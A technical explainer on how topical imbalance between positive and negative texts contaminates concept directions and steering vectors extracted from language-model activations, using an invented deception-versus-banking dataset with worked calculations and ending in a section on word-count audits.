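# Contextual bias in contrastive datasets for concept directions

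## How a set of opposed texts defines a concept direction

A concept direction is a vector that researchers compute from a language model's internal state and take to represent a property of text, such as deception, refusal or positive sentiment. They use it to measure how strongly a text shows the property, or to push the model's output towards or away from the property. Researchers usually find such a vector by assembling a contrastive dataset, in which the positive texts show the property (the target concept) and the negative texts do not. They run all the texts through the model and compute the direction in which the two groups differ. The method has become cheap. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) obtained directions for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts from about two million machine-written stories, which cost roughly 500 dollars to generate.

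If most of the deceptive passages concern bank accounts and most of the honest ones do not, the two groups differ in subject as well as in honesty, and the direction reflects both differences. Contextual bias here means a systematic difference in subject matter or vocabulary between the positive and negative texts. Context words are words such as "account" or "password" that belong to the setting of a passage rather than to the deception in it.

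### Activations and directions

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a long list of numbers, called a vector. The model's layers then update each vector one after another, using information from earlier tokens. Qwen3-8B, one of the six models that Scherbakov and colleagues studied, has 36 layers. An activation is the vector for one token at one layer, or the average of such vectors over a whole text. Because earlier tokens affect the vector, the activation for "account" in a fraudulent email differs from the one in a travel memoir.

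An activation with several thousand numbers is a point in a space of several thousand dimensions, and a direction in that space is a vector with the same number of entries. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models encode concepts as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form, in which every feature a network uses corresponds to a direction, from a weak form, in which some do. Several models are counterexamples to the strong form because they arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form has considerable support, including work on sentiment, truthfulness and refusal, but support for one concept in one model does not carry over to other concepts or models.

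How the researcher defines the concept also matters. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a small model that other researchers had trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear classifiers that used the model's activations to predict whether a square held a black or a white stone were only 62 to 75% accurate. When the experimenters relabelled the same stones as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99% at the fourth of seven layers. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about a linear representation has a definite meaning only for a particular model, layer, definition of the feature and evaluation dataset. For anyone who builds a contrastive dataset, the definition and the dataset are hard to separate, because the texts are the working definition of the concept.

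### From texts to a vector

The researcher runs each positive and negative text through the model and records the activations at a chosen layer. A text of 300 tokens yields 300 vectors at that layer, which the researcher then pools into one. Scherbakov and colleagues average the vectors for all tokens of a story after the first fifty. Others keep the vector from a single token. *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) uses the answer token of a multiple-choice question, and *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) uses the last token of a short prompt.

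Write $h(x)$ for the pooled activation of text $x$, $P$ for the set of positive texts and $N$ for the set of negative ones. The difference-in-means vector is

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x \in N} h(x).$$

It points from the centre of the negative activations to the centre of the positive ones. The main alternative is a linear probe, a classifier that learns a weight vector $w$ and a constant $b$ from the labelled activations and gives each text the score

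$$s(x) = w \cdot h(x) + b.$$

The dot product is large when the activation lies far along $w$. Logistic regression, the usual choice, adjusts $w$ and $b$ to bring $1/(1+e^{-s(x)})$ as close as possible to 1 for positive texts and 0 for negative ones. A researcher can also skip training and use $v$ in place of $w$.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, give a reason to prefer the difference in means for steering. They prove that if we add one fixed vector $v$ to the activation $h_-$ of each negative text, the mean of the differences brings it closest to the activation $h_+$ of its positive partner, in the sense of minimising the expected squared error, $\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_+ - h_- - v\rVert^2$. Their experiments on Llama-7B-Chat are consistent with this. On multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, the mean difference gave higher accuracy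 in every case than a classifier's weight vector or two variants based on principal components (the directions of greatest variation). But the proof holds whatever else differs between the positive and negative texts. If the positive partners are also more often about banking, the vector that minimises the error includes a shift towards banking.

### Scoring and steering

To score a new text, the researcher computes its activation and takes the dot product with the direction. Scherbakov and colleagues use the cosine instead, which divides out the lengths of the two vectors and leaves only the angle between them; 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle, and −1 the opposite direction. The common measure of how well such scores separate two groups is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a random positive text scores above a random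 negative one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr\big(s(x_+) > s(x_-)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr\big(s(x_+) = s(x_-)\big).$$

If two deceptive texts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the deceptive text scores higher in three of the four deceptive-honest pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC doesn't require a cut-off between "deceptive" and "honest", so it is convenient for comparing directions whose scores are on different scales.

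Steering uses the same kind of vector in the other direction, to change the output. While the model generates text, the researcher replaces the activation $h$ at some layer with

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where the number $\alpha$ sets the strength and a negative $\alpha$ pushes towards the opposite pole. The later layers then work from the altered activation. In one of the examples from Scherbakov and colleagues, a Llama model received the request to write a short social-media post on whether people can change their economic circumstances. With a push towards hardiness it praised determination and hard work. With the same push towards helplessness it described people as stuck in the bracket they were born into.

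### Matched pairs and independent sets

Researchers fill $P$ and $N$ in two ways. The first uses matched pairs, each a positive and a negative text written to differ only in the target concept. The strictest version changes a single word. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), a language model supplies 100 subjects for each concept, and a template turns each subject into two sentences, such as "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad". Longer texts need a looser match. Scherbakov and colleagues have the generator write a setup with a protagonist and shared constraints, then two stories from that setup, one for each pole. This is meant to keep the cast, setting and progression constant.

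Independent sets come from separate sources or separate prompts, and no text in one set has a partner in the other. Researchers hope only that the two sets are alike on average. The choice of design often depends on what data exist, and one study can use both paired and independent sets. For example, *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) uses unpaired sentences from the SST-2 dataset for sentiment, and correct and incorrect answers to the same TruthfulQA question for truthfulness.

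Matching helps because it balances the composition of the two sets, so that a story about a bank on the positive side has a counterpart about a bank on the negative side. As Wang and colleagues note, averaging the differences within pairs gives the same vector as subtracting one class mean from the other. Shuffling the partners at random would therefore leave $v$ unchanged.

*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a common fallback for when no matched texts are available, which is to subtract the mean of the full dataset from the mean of the positive texts. If positive texts make up a fraction $p$ of the full dataset, the result is $(1-p)$ times the ordinary difference between the mean of the positive texts and the mean of the rest. The vector is shorter but has the same direction, so subtracting the full mean removes no more of the subject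 matter than subtracting the mean of the rest.

The meaning of a direction also depends on the choice of negatives. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, allows negative samples that are either the opposite of the concept or merely independent of it. According to Scherbakov and colleagues, a vector that contrasts calm with the average of many other emotions, most of them unpleasant, largely follows a general axis from negative to positive feeling, whereas contrasting calm with anxious isolates something narrower. They add that when a model generates texts independently for each emotion, topic, register and narrative can also enter the vector.

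Pairing texts does not guarantee that they differ only in the intended concept. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) illustrates this with prompts for an image generator. The pairs should differ only in age, but they contrast a young woman with an old man, so the resulting vector changes the gender of the person in the picture as well as their age.

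### What the labels leave out

The formula for $v$ contains only activations and their division into two sets, with no term for deception. Any average difference between the sets that is reflected in the activations at the chosen layer can therefore enter the vector, whether or not the researcher intended it. A linear probe has the same limitation because it is trained on the same activations and labels. Wang and colleagues list length, syntax, word overlap, answer format and task framing among the things that often differ, and they discard any pair of clue lists whose lengths differ by more than two tokens. Subject matter can also enter the vector. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026), the experimenters deliberately introduced a topic imbalance, and it appeared in the mean-difference vector.

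An invented dataset will serve as the running example. Suppose a researcher wants a direction for deception and collects 200 deceptive and 200 honest passages from separate sources. Many of the deceptive ones come from reports of online fraud, so their settings are lopsided:

| Invented dataset | Banking or online accounts | Other settings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive passages | 140 | 60 | 200 |
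| Honest passages | 20 | 180 | 200 |

In a typical deceptive passage, a caller poses as the bank's security team and asks for a password. One of the 60 deceptive passages on other topics might describe a builder who plasters over damp before a sale. A few of the honest passages are about bank clerks who point out a fee the customer had missed, and many more are about hikers, cooks and neighbours. All 400 labels are correct. Yet a rule that ignores honesty and calls a passage deceptive whenever it concerns banking or online accounts correctly labels 140 deceptive and 180 honest passages, or 80% of the total. The researcher wanted to capture the difference between lying and telling the truth, but most of the passages can also be separated by topic.

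### Random noise and systematic bias

Adding more texts averages out random noise in a concept's vector, but it does not remove contextual bias. The noise arises because any finite sample of texts has accidental features, which have a larger effect when the sample is small. Scherbakov and colleagues measured this effect by extracting the same concept's vector from separate samples of stories. With 8 stories per pole, two vectors had a cosine of 0.39 to 0.47, depending on the model. With 128 stories per pole, the cosine rose to between 0.91 and 0.93. Vectors from two halves of the full set, with 500 stories per pole in each half, had a cosine of 0.994 to 0.995.

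Systematic bias does not. In statistics the bias of an estimate is its expected value minus the true value, so it remains however large the sample. *Genesis Steering* (2026), a paper on the choice of training data for steering vectors, applies the definition to the two class means:

$$\mathrm{bias}(\hat\mu) = \mathbb{E}[\hat\mu] - \mu, \qquad \mathrm{bias}(v) = \mathrm{bias}(\hat\mu_+) - \mathrm{bias}(\hat\mu_-).$$

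In that paper, $\mu$ is the true mean of the fine-tuning data, but the definition also applies to a mean over passages with a fair mix of settings. In the second equation, an excess of banking cancels in the subtraction if it shifts both class means equally, but remains if it occurs in only one class.

In the invented dataset, adding passages would shrink a gap caused by chance but not one caused by the choice of sources. If both sets drew their passages from a common pool in which 40% concern banking or online accounts, chance alone would typically make the two shares differ by about 25 percentage points with 8 passages per side, 5 points with 200, and 1.5 points with 2,000. The actual gap is 60 points (70% against 10%) and comes from the researcher's choice of sources. Another 1,800 passages per side from the same sources would leave it at about 60.

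Real measurements show the same pattern. Braun and colleagues computed steering vectors for 36 behaviours with Llama2-7B-Chat and found that, with 200 to 500 samples, vectors from repeated draws had cosines above 0.99. When they kept the samples and changed the type of prompt (by adding an instruction, worked examples or a pre-filled answer), the cosines between the resulting vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. The effect was smaller in the stories of Scherbakov and colleagues, where two language models each wrote half of the corpus. The vectors from the two halves had a cosine of about 0.87, compared with 0.994 for random halves of the same size. These results don't show which vector is closer to the concept, but they do show that close agreement between repeated samples from one source is evidence of little beyond low sampling noise.

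A clean separation of the two classes has the same weakness. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) divide the squared length of the mean difference by the spread within the classes. In a synthetic experiment, this signal-to-noise ratio closely tracked the match between the recovered and the true direction (rank correlation 0.91). But the synthetic noise followed the same distribution in both classes. In the deception dataset, the surplus of banking passages also lengthens the mean difference, so it can raise the ratio while turning the vector away from deception. Bhattarai and Alhanai warn that a direction from finite contrastive data may contain other factors that co-occur with the concept.

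## How context words enter the direction

The surplus of banking passages in the invented dataset rotates the direction by an amount that depends on how strongly the activations reflect a passage's subject. A model with two axes is enough to calculate this amount.

Suppose the pooled activation depends on only two properties of a passage: whether it is deceptive, and whether it concerns banking. Words such as "account" and "password" change the vectors for their own and later tokens, and averaging over the passage turns these changes into a single shift along a topic axis. Deception produces a shift along a concept axis, at right angles to the topic axis. In symbols,

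$$h(x) = a\,c(x)\,e_c + b\,t(x)\,e_t + \varepsilon,$$

where $c(x)$ is 1 for a deceptive passage and 0 for an honest one, $t(x)$ is 1 for a banking passage and 0 for any other, $e_c$ and $e_t$ are unit vectors along the two axes, and $\varepsilon$ is noise that averages to zero. The numbers $a$ and $b$ are the sizes of the two shifts (so $b$ is no longer the constant of a linear probe).

### The topic component of the vector

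Let $p_+$ be the share of positive texts on the topic and $p_-$ the share of negative ones. The average deceptive passage lies at $(a, b p_+)$, with the concept axis first, and the average honest passage at $(0, b p_-)$. The difference in means is therefore

$$v = \big(a,\; b\,(p_+ - p_-)\big).$$

Suppose the topic shifts the activation twice as far as deception does, so that $a = 1$ and $b = 2$. Since 70% of the dataset's deceptive passages and 10% of its honest ones are about banking, the vector $v$ is $(1, 1.2)$. Its cosine is 0.64 with the concept axis and 0.77 with the topic axis, so the "deception direction" is closer to banking than to deception. Steering by adding $v$ once moves an activation the full distance from honest to deceptive and also 60% of the distance from other settings to banking. In the planted-topic experiment of *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*,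 which used real activations, the cosine between an uncorrected mean-based vector and the topic direction reached 0.85.

The topic component of $v$ is $b$ times the gap between the two shares, so if 70% of the passages on both sides concerned banking, $v$ would be $(1, 0)$. With $b = 2$, a gap of 50 percentage points makes the topic component as long as the concept component. If the topic shifted activations five times as far as deception does, a gap of 20 points would be enough. The problem is therefore worst when the concept shifts activations only slightly and the topic shifts them a lot.

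Real texts differ in many context features at once, and small imbalances add up. For example, 25 features along orthogonal axes, with $b = 2$ and a gap of 10 percentage points, each contribute 0.2. Together they form a component of length $\sqrt{25 \times 0.2^2} = 1$, the same length as the concept component.

### Errors in ranking

Without noise there are only four possible activations, and each has one score on $v$:

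| Passage | Position (concept, topic) | Score on $v = (1, 1.2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive, banking | (1, 2) | 3.4 |
| Honest, banking | (0, 2) | 2.4 |
| Deceptive, other setting | (1, 0) | 1.0 |
| Honest, other setting | (0, 0) | 0 |

The bank clerk who points out a missed fee scores 2.4, while the builder who plasters over damp scores 1.0. The direction misranks a pair only when the honest passage is about banking and the deceptive one is not. In the dataset, 10% of honest passages are about banking and 30% of deceptive ones are on other subjects, so these pairs make up 3% of all deceptive-honest pairs and the AUROC is 0.97. On new data in which half of each class concerns banking, they make up a quarter of the pairs, and the AUROC drops to 0.75. If the imbalance were reversed, with banking in 10% of deceptive and 70% of honest passages, the AUROC would drop to 0.37, below chance.

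The errors also appear only once the gap in shares passes a threshold. A deceptive passage on another subject scores $a^2$, and an honest banking passage scores $b^2(p_+ - p_-)$. With $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, the honest passage scores higher once the gap exceeds 25 percentage points. With a smaller gap, noiseless scores would rank every pair correctly even though the vector had a banking component, so a perfect AUROC on one dataset does not show that the direction represents only deception.

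### Why a trained probe can differ

A linear probe trained on the same 400 passages need not end up at $(1, 1.2)$, because training takes account of how much the activations vary within each class. Fisher's linear discriminant shows the effect in closed form. It multiplies the mean difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance matrix $\Sigma_W$,

$$w = \Sigma_W^{-1} v,$$

and when the two axes vary independently within each class, this just divides each component of $v$ by the variance along its axis.

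With normally distributed noise of variance 0.25 on each axis, the concept axis has no other variation within a class, since every deceptive passage has $c = 1$. Each class contains both banking and non-banking passages, which adds variance along the topic axis: $4 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.84$ among the deceptive passages and $4 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.36$ among the honest ones. The average is 0.60, so the total with noise is 0.85. The discriminant's weights are then $1/0.25 = 4$ for the concept and $1.2/0.85 = 1.41$ for the topic, and its cosine with the concept axis is 0.94. The discriminant can make this correction because the dataset includes 60 deceptive passages on other subjects and 20 honest ones about banking, so the topic varies within each class.

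| Direction, with noise | Weights (concept, topic) | Cosine to concept | AUROC, dataset's own mix | AUROC, half of each class on banking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 1, 1.2 | 0.64 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Linear discriminant | 4, 1.41 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Concept axis alone | 1, 0 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

On the dataset's own mix of contexts, the discriminant predicts the label better than the true concept axis does, because banking is informative about the label there. A researcher who chose between the two directions using held-out passages from the same sources would therefore pick the discriminant, even though it has a banking component that the concept axis lacks.

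If topic and label always coincide, the correction no longer changes the direction. With $p_+ = 1$ and $p_- = 0$, the topic does not vary within either class, and both axes have variance 0.25. The weights become 4 for the concept and 8 for the topic, which is the same direction as the difference in means, $(1, 2)$. Every passage lies near $(0, 0)$ or $(1, 2)$, and the data do not show which axis is deception and which is banking. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, comparing two classes can separate the concepts unique to each class from the rest. Here deception and banking are both unique to the positive class, so the comparison separates them from the other concepts but not from each other.

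### When the correction misleads

The discriminant was more faithful to the concept than the mean difference because the topic was unbalanced and its axis was at right angles to the concept's. The mean difference is more faithful when the topic is balanced and the axes are not at right angles. For example, if half of each class concerns banking and the topic axis lies at 60 degrees to the concept axis, the topic cancels from the mean difference, which then points exactly along the concept. The discriminant's weights become $(3.2, -1.39)$, a direction 23 degrees off the concept, on the side away from the topic. This tilt reduces the topic's effect on the score, so the discriminant classifies better than the mean difference, although its direction is less accurate.

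In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) raise this problem for logistic regression and propose the mean difference to fix it. They work with simple true and false statements, such as claims that a city is in a given country. Their argument assumes that the other feature varies independently of whether the statement is true. For new texts from the same distribution as the training texts, they do apply the covariance correction, which makes their probe equal to the linear discriminant.

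Research on concept vectors in other neural networks has found the same condition. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) reports a two-dimensional simulation in which a classifier's weight vector diverges from the true concept direction, while a vector fitted to the pattern of activations that accompanies the label recovers it. For two classes, this pattern-based vector is the mean difference up to scale. But when the labels of two concepts are correlated, it points along a superposition of both, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) notes. To avoid this mixture when estimating the confounder's direction, that study usually takes all the training samples from a single class. In the invented dataset, 87.5% of the 160 banking passages are deceptive, compared with 25% of the 240 others. Comparing the two groups would therefore give a topic direction of $(0.625, 2)$,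 which includes some deception. Comparing only the honest passages in each group would give $(0, 2)$.

A probe can take up the topic even when the overall shares are equal. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, study classifiers trained for maximum margin, that is, for the largest distance between the boundary and the nearest training text. They prove that such a classifier gives weight to a correlated feature even when the concept's own features separate the classes perfectly. The feature need only agree with the label on the texts nearest to the boundary of a classifier that uses the concept alone. (The proof also assumes fixed activations, centred at zero, with separate coordinates for the concept and the other feature.)

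Four texts are enough to see it. Centre both axes at zero, with $+1$ for banking and $-1$ for other settings:

- a borderline deception about banking, at $(1, 1)$
- a blatant deception elsewhere, at $(3, -1)$
- a borderline honest passage elsewhere, at $(-1, -1)$
- a plainly honest passage about banking, at $(-3, 1)$

Half the texts in each class are about banking, and the difference in means is $(4, 0)$, which has no topic component. The concept axis gives a margin of 1, but tilting the direction to $(1, 1)$ gives the maximum margin of 1.41, so a maximum-margin probe weights banking as heavily as deception. Logistic regression also approaches this direction if the classes are separable and training runs long enough without a penalty on large weights. With several thousand dimensions and a few hundred texts, the classes usually are separable. Balancing the topic counts therefore keeps topic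 out of the mean difference more reliably than out of a probe's direction.

### Reading a concept and changing it

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured what happens between the two extremes. They define a family of directions

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1} v,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. A small $\lambda$ applies nearly the full covariance correction, and a very large one leaves the mean difference. They express $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per dimension. In the two-axis example $\tau$ is 0.55, and the cosine with the concept axis falls from 0.94 at $\lambda = 0$ to 0.82 at $\tau$, 0.68 at $10\tau$ and 0.64 for the mean difference itself.

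The experiments used three instruction-tuned models of 8 to 12 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The concepts were truthfulness, from TruthfulQA answers, and sentiment, from 2,000 Yelp reviews. In all six combinations of model and concept, probing worked best near $\lambda = \tau$, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on held-out texts, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Steering was strongest at larger $\lambda$, between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$. Sadeghi and Becker compared steering at equal side effect, measured as the change in the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences. The direction at $\lambda = \tau$ then changed the models' preference for true answers 21 to 64% as much as the mean difference did.

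For sentiment, an intermediate direction initially steered 27 to 56% better than the mean difference. But the probe used the first 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 and a closing phrase. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for both, the gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The best probe and the best steering direction still differed in all six cases.

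They explain the separation by the difference between a filter and a pattern. A probe is a filter, which suppresses whatever varies within the classes so that this variation does not obscure the score. The mean difference is the pattern by which the classes differ, and multiplying the discriminant by the full covariance matrix of the activations recovers a multiple of $v$. In the two-axis example, this turns $(4, 1.41)$ back into a multiple of $(1, 1.2)$ and restores all the banking that the probe had suppressed. On biased texts, the better steering vector may therefore well be the more contaminated one. Whether this happened with TruthfulQA or Yelp is unknown, since Sadeghi and Becker scored the target behaviour and the overall side effect but did not measure subject matter separately.

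A theorem from the research group EleutherAI gives another reason to steer with the mean difference, but with the same limitation. Every linear predictor that does better than a constant guess at the labels, under any convex loss that falls as the score moves towards the correct label, has a positive dot product with the mean difference. Moving an activation along $v$ therefore raises the scores of all these predictors. EleutherAI also proves that no other direction of the same length has a better worst case over them. The guarantee is meant for researchers whose labels are noisy or only roughly match the model's own concept. But on the invented dataset, a banking detector also does better than a constant guess, so the guarantee covers it as well as a deception detector. The banking detector's dot product with $v$ is 1.2, compared with 1 for a deception detector of the same length.

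Pushing $\lambda$ towards zero does not solve the contamination problem either. With fewer texts than dimensions, $\Sigma_W$ has no inverse, and as $\lambda$ shrinks the direction approaches the part of $v$ that lies along directions in which texts of the same class do not vary. Much of that part may be due to chance. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) finds that unpenalized probes fitted by ordinary least squares concentrate their weight on low-variance noise directions. These directions covaried with the target no more than sampling error would produce, they did not replicate on a separate sample of prompts, and interventions along them did not change the output as a real feature would.

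### What matched pairs cancel

In a matched pair, the difference between the two activations is

$$h(x_+) - h(x_-) = a\,e_c + b\,\big(t(x_+) - t(x_-)\big)\,e_t + \text{noise}.$$

If both texts are about a bank, the topic term is zero, whatever the size of $b$. The same is true of any other property the two texts share, including those the researcher never thought of. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) describes the ideal case, in which subtracting one member of each pair from the other increases variance along the direction from one member to the other and reduces it to zero in every other direction.

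Occasional topic mismatches within pairs have little effect on the direction. If 10 of 200 pairs have a banking text only on the deceptive side, the gap is 5 percentage points, the topic component is 0.1, and the cosine with the concept axis is still 0.995. Mismatches in opposite directions offset each other, but a difference that goes the same way across many pairs remains in the direction. If a generator adds a note of urgency to every deceptive version, urgency has $p_+ = 1$ and $p_- = 0$, and no method can tell it from deception, as in the banking case with the same values. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* makes the same point about topic, style, formatting and response length, and adds that implicit imbalances can remain even after explicit balancing.

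Such a difference cancels only if other texts have the opposite difference. For example, "Paris" and "France" are closely associated, so the true statement that Paris is in France is also probable. In Marks and Tegmark's city dataset, truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text correlate at 0.85. In the negated versions, which state that a city is not in a given country, the correlation is $-0.63$. A direction from the first set alone could partly represent close association. Combining the two sets brings $p_+ - p_-$ for that feature closer to zero, even though the negated statements contain almost the same words.

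The two-axis model also assumes that deception shifts the activation in the same way in every setting. Suppose instead that deception in a banking passage adds a shift $g$ on a third axis, because fraud differs from other lies. If a share $q$ of the pairs concerns banking, the mean difference becomes $a\,e_c + q g\,e_3$. Perfectly matched pairs cancel the setting's own contribution but not the second term, so the direction can still be specific to the settings in which the pairs were written. With $q = 1$, it is a direction for banking fraud in particular.

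*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) considers a method that recovers the varying concepts only up to a linear mixture, so each learned steering vector can change all of them. Undoing the mixture requires, for each concept, paired samples that vary only in that concept. Deception pairs in which urgency also varies do not meet this requirement, even if they are labeled "matched".

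### Whether outputs can single out one vector

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that if the texts leave a vector's content uncertain, steering with the vector and examining the output cannot settle it, because many different vectors have the same effect. A quantity is identifiable if different values always produce different observations. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) describes a general trade-off for learned representations, in which narrowing the set of indistinguishable solutions usually requires stronger assumptions.

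The argument starts from a linear approximation. For a small push, the model's output scores over its vocabulary (the logits) are roughly

$$o(x, v, \alpha) \approx o(x, 0) + \alpha\, J(x)\, v,$$

where the Jacobian $J(x)$ is the matrix of rates at which each logit changes with each entry of the activation. If some vector $v_0$ satisfies $J(x)\,v_0 = 0$, then $v + v_0$ produces the same logits as $v$. So does $v$ plus any multiple of $v_0$, which makes infinitely many equivalent steering vectors. Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that the model is differentiable almost everywhere, that the prompts vary enough to reveal the trait, and that steering has some effect. They explicitly allow confounding between the trait and the prompts. Their result therefore concerns clean and contaminated datasets alike, and better pairs would not avoid it.

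The existence of a $v_0$ that works for every prompt needs evidence. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate the size of the inert space from the covariance of activations over 200 prompts, and find that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct uses about 60 of its 4,096 dimensions. But a covariance matrix computed from 200 activations has rank at most 199, however many dimensions the model uses. It also measures where activations vary, not where the output is insensitive, and Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not verify that the directions with little variation are the ones that have little effect on the output.

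They also steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with vectors for five traits, each computed from 50 contrastive pairs. Adding a random direction orthogonal to $v$ hardly changed the trait scores that separate classifiers gave to the output. The average effect size (Cohen's $d$, the difference in means divided by the standard deviation) was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, and they count anything under 0.2 as equivalent. However, the logits did shift, which would not happen if the added direction lay in the inert space. Adding an orthogonal direction of the same length as $v$ shifted the logits 85 to 105% as far as steering itself did in Qwen, and 54 to 84% as far in Llama.

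Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that these shifts are smaller than the distance between the logits under $v$ and those under an unrelated random vector, with ratios of 0.47 to 0.73. But in the linear approximation, the logits under two unrelated vectors with equally large effects are $\sqrt{2}$ times as far from each other as from the unsteered logits. That alone predicts a ratio of 0.71, and the five Qwen ratios range from 0.67 to 0.73. The experiments are better evidence that trait classifiers fail to detect large changes in the output than that the changes are absent.

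This weaker finding is the one that matters for contextual bias. A banking component changes which words the model produces, but a classifier that scores only deception would show the same increase from $(1, 0)$ as from $(1, 1.2)$ and would not detect the drift towards passwords and accounts.

Venkatesh and Kurapath's own prompts show how easily such a component could arise. They print one example pair for each trait:

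| Trait | Positive prompt asks for | Negative prompt asks for | What else changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | A professional email on quarterly performance | A text to a friend about the quarter | Medium and recipient |
| Politeness | A diplomatic response to a colleague's criticism | A blunt reply to someone's criticism | Recipient |
| Truthfulness | An accurate summary of an event | Invented details about the event | Kind of task |
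| Sentiment | An enthusiastic review of a product | A negative review of a product | Little in the setting |
| Agreeableness | Warm support for a colleague's proposal | Sharp objections to a colleague's proposal | Little in the setting |

The prompts come from templates. If the formality template makes every formal prompt an email to the office and every informal prompt a message to a friend, then medium and recipient always change along with formality, and the vector is as much a direction for office email as for formal language. The agreeableness pair avoids this problem because the colleague and the proposal appear on both sides.

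Venkatesh and Kurapath also compared steering with $v$ against steering with $v$ plus an orthogonal direction on prompts like those used for extraction, prompts on other topics, and prompts in other genres. Most differences were small, and changing the topic or genre caused no breakdown. The largest differences, about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, appeared on prompts like those used for extraction, so these two traits fail the equivalence test at the paper's threshold of 0.2. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute these differences to greater variance in the classifier scores, but a larger standard deviation lowers Cohen's $d$ for a given difference in means, so greater variance could at most make the estimates erratic.

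The experiment also changes the topic only after $v$ is computed, so it does not test whether $v$ encodes the topic of its training pairs. That test would require computing a second formality vector from prompts that swap the email and the text message between sides, or use the same medium on both, and comparing it with the first.

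## Finding the context words by counting

Comparing how often words appear on each side of a contrastive dataset reveals much of its topical imbalance without running the model. Word counts estimate $p_+ - p_-$, the difference between the shares of positive and negative texts on a topic. They don't estimate $b$, the distance that the topic moves an activation, so they show which topics may have affected the direction, but not by how much.

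### Label cues in text classification

Researchers in text classification developed these counts for a similar problem. In natural language inference, a system receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). For a dataset called SNLI, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) showed that a simple classifier could label 67% of the hypotheses correctly without seeing the premise, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. They call the patterns that make this possible "annotation artifacts".

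To find the words responsible, they computed the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of each word $w$ with each label $c$,

$$\mathrm{PMI}(w, c) = \log \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)},$$

which is positive when the word and the label occur together more often than they would by chance. "Outdoors", "animal" and "instrument" ranked high for entailment, apparently because workers had generalised from beaches, dogs and guitars. Negations such as "nobody" and "no" marked contradictions. So did "cat", probably because many premises described photographs of dogs. The example in the workers' own instructions had an entailed hypothesis about animals outdoors, which Gururangan and colleagues think primed them. The examples in a generator's prompt could do the same to machine-written contrastive texts. None of the top five contradiction words appeared in more than 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions, which suggests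 that the classifier relied on many weak cues and not on a few strong ones.

PMI misses some of those weak cues. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) point out that when the classes are equally large, ranking words by PMI is the same as ranking them by the share of their occurrences that fall in one class, however few occurrences there are. Their significance test also flagged very common words with a mild skew, such as "for" and "to" in neutral hypotheses and "there" and "near" in entailed ones. When they gave single words as input to a model trained on SNLI, the probability it assigned to a class was on average 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the 50 words the test linked most strongly to that class than for the 50 it linked least. They acknowledge that one-word inputs are unnatural, but the result suggests that a mild skew in a common word can affect what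 a model learns.

### Counting texts rather than occurrences

To audit a contrastive dataset, the researcher first normalises the texts by converting them to lower case and stripping the punctuation, so that "Account," and "account" count as one word. *Patterns vs. Patients* (2025), which compares the reasons that clinicians and language models gave for diagnoses of personality disorder, also removes digits and the formatting marks typical of model output. Such features may differ between the classes of a contrastive dataset, so it is worth counting quotation marks, digits, headings and line breaks before deleting them. It is also worth counting two-word phrases. *IndoNLI* (2021), which introduces an inference dataset in Indonesian, reports that some of the dataset's most distinctive words were parts of longer expressions.

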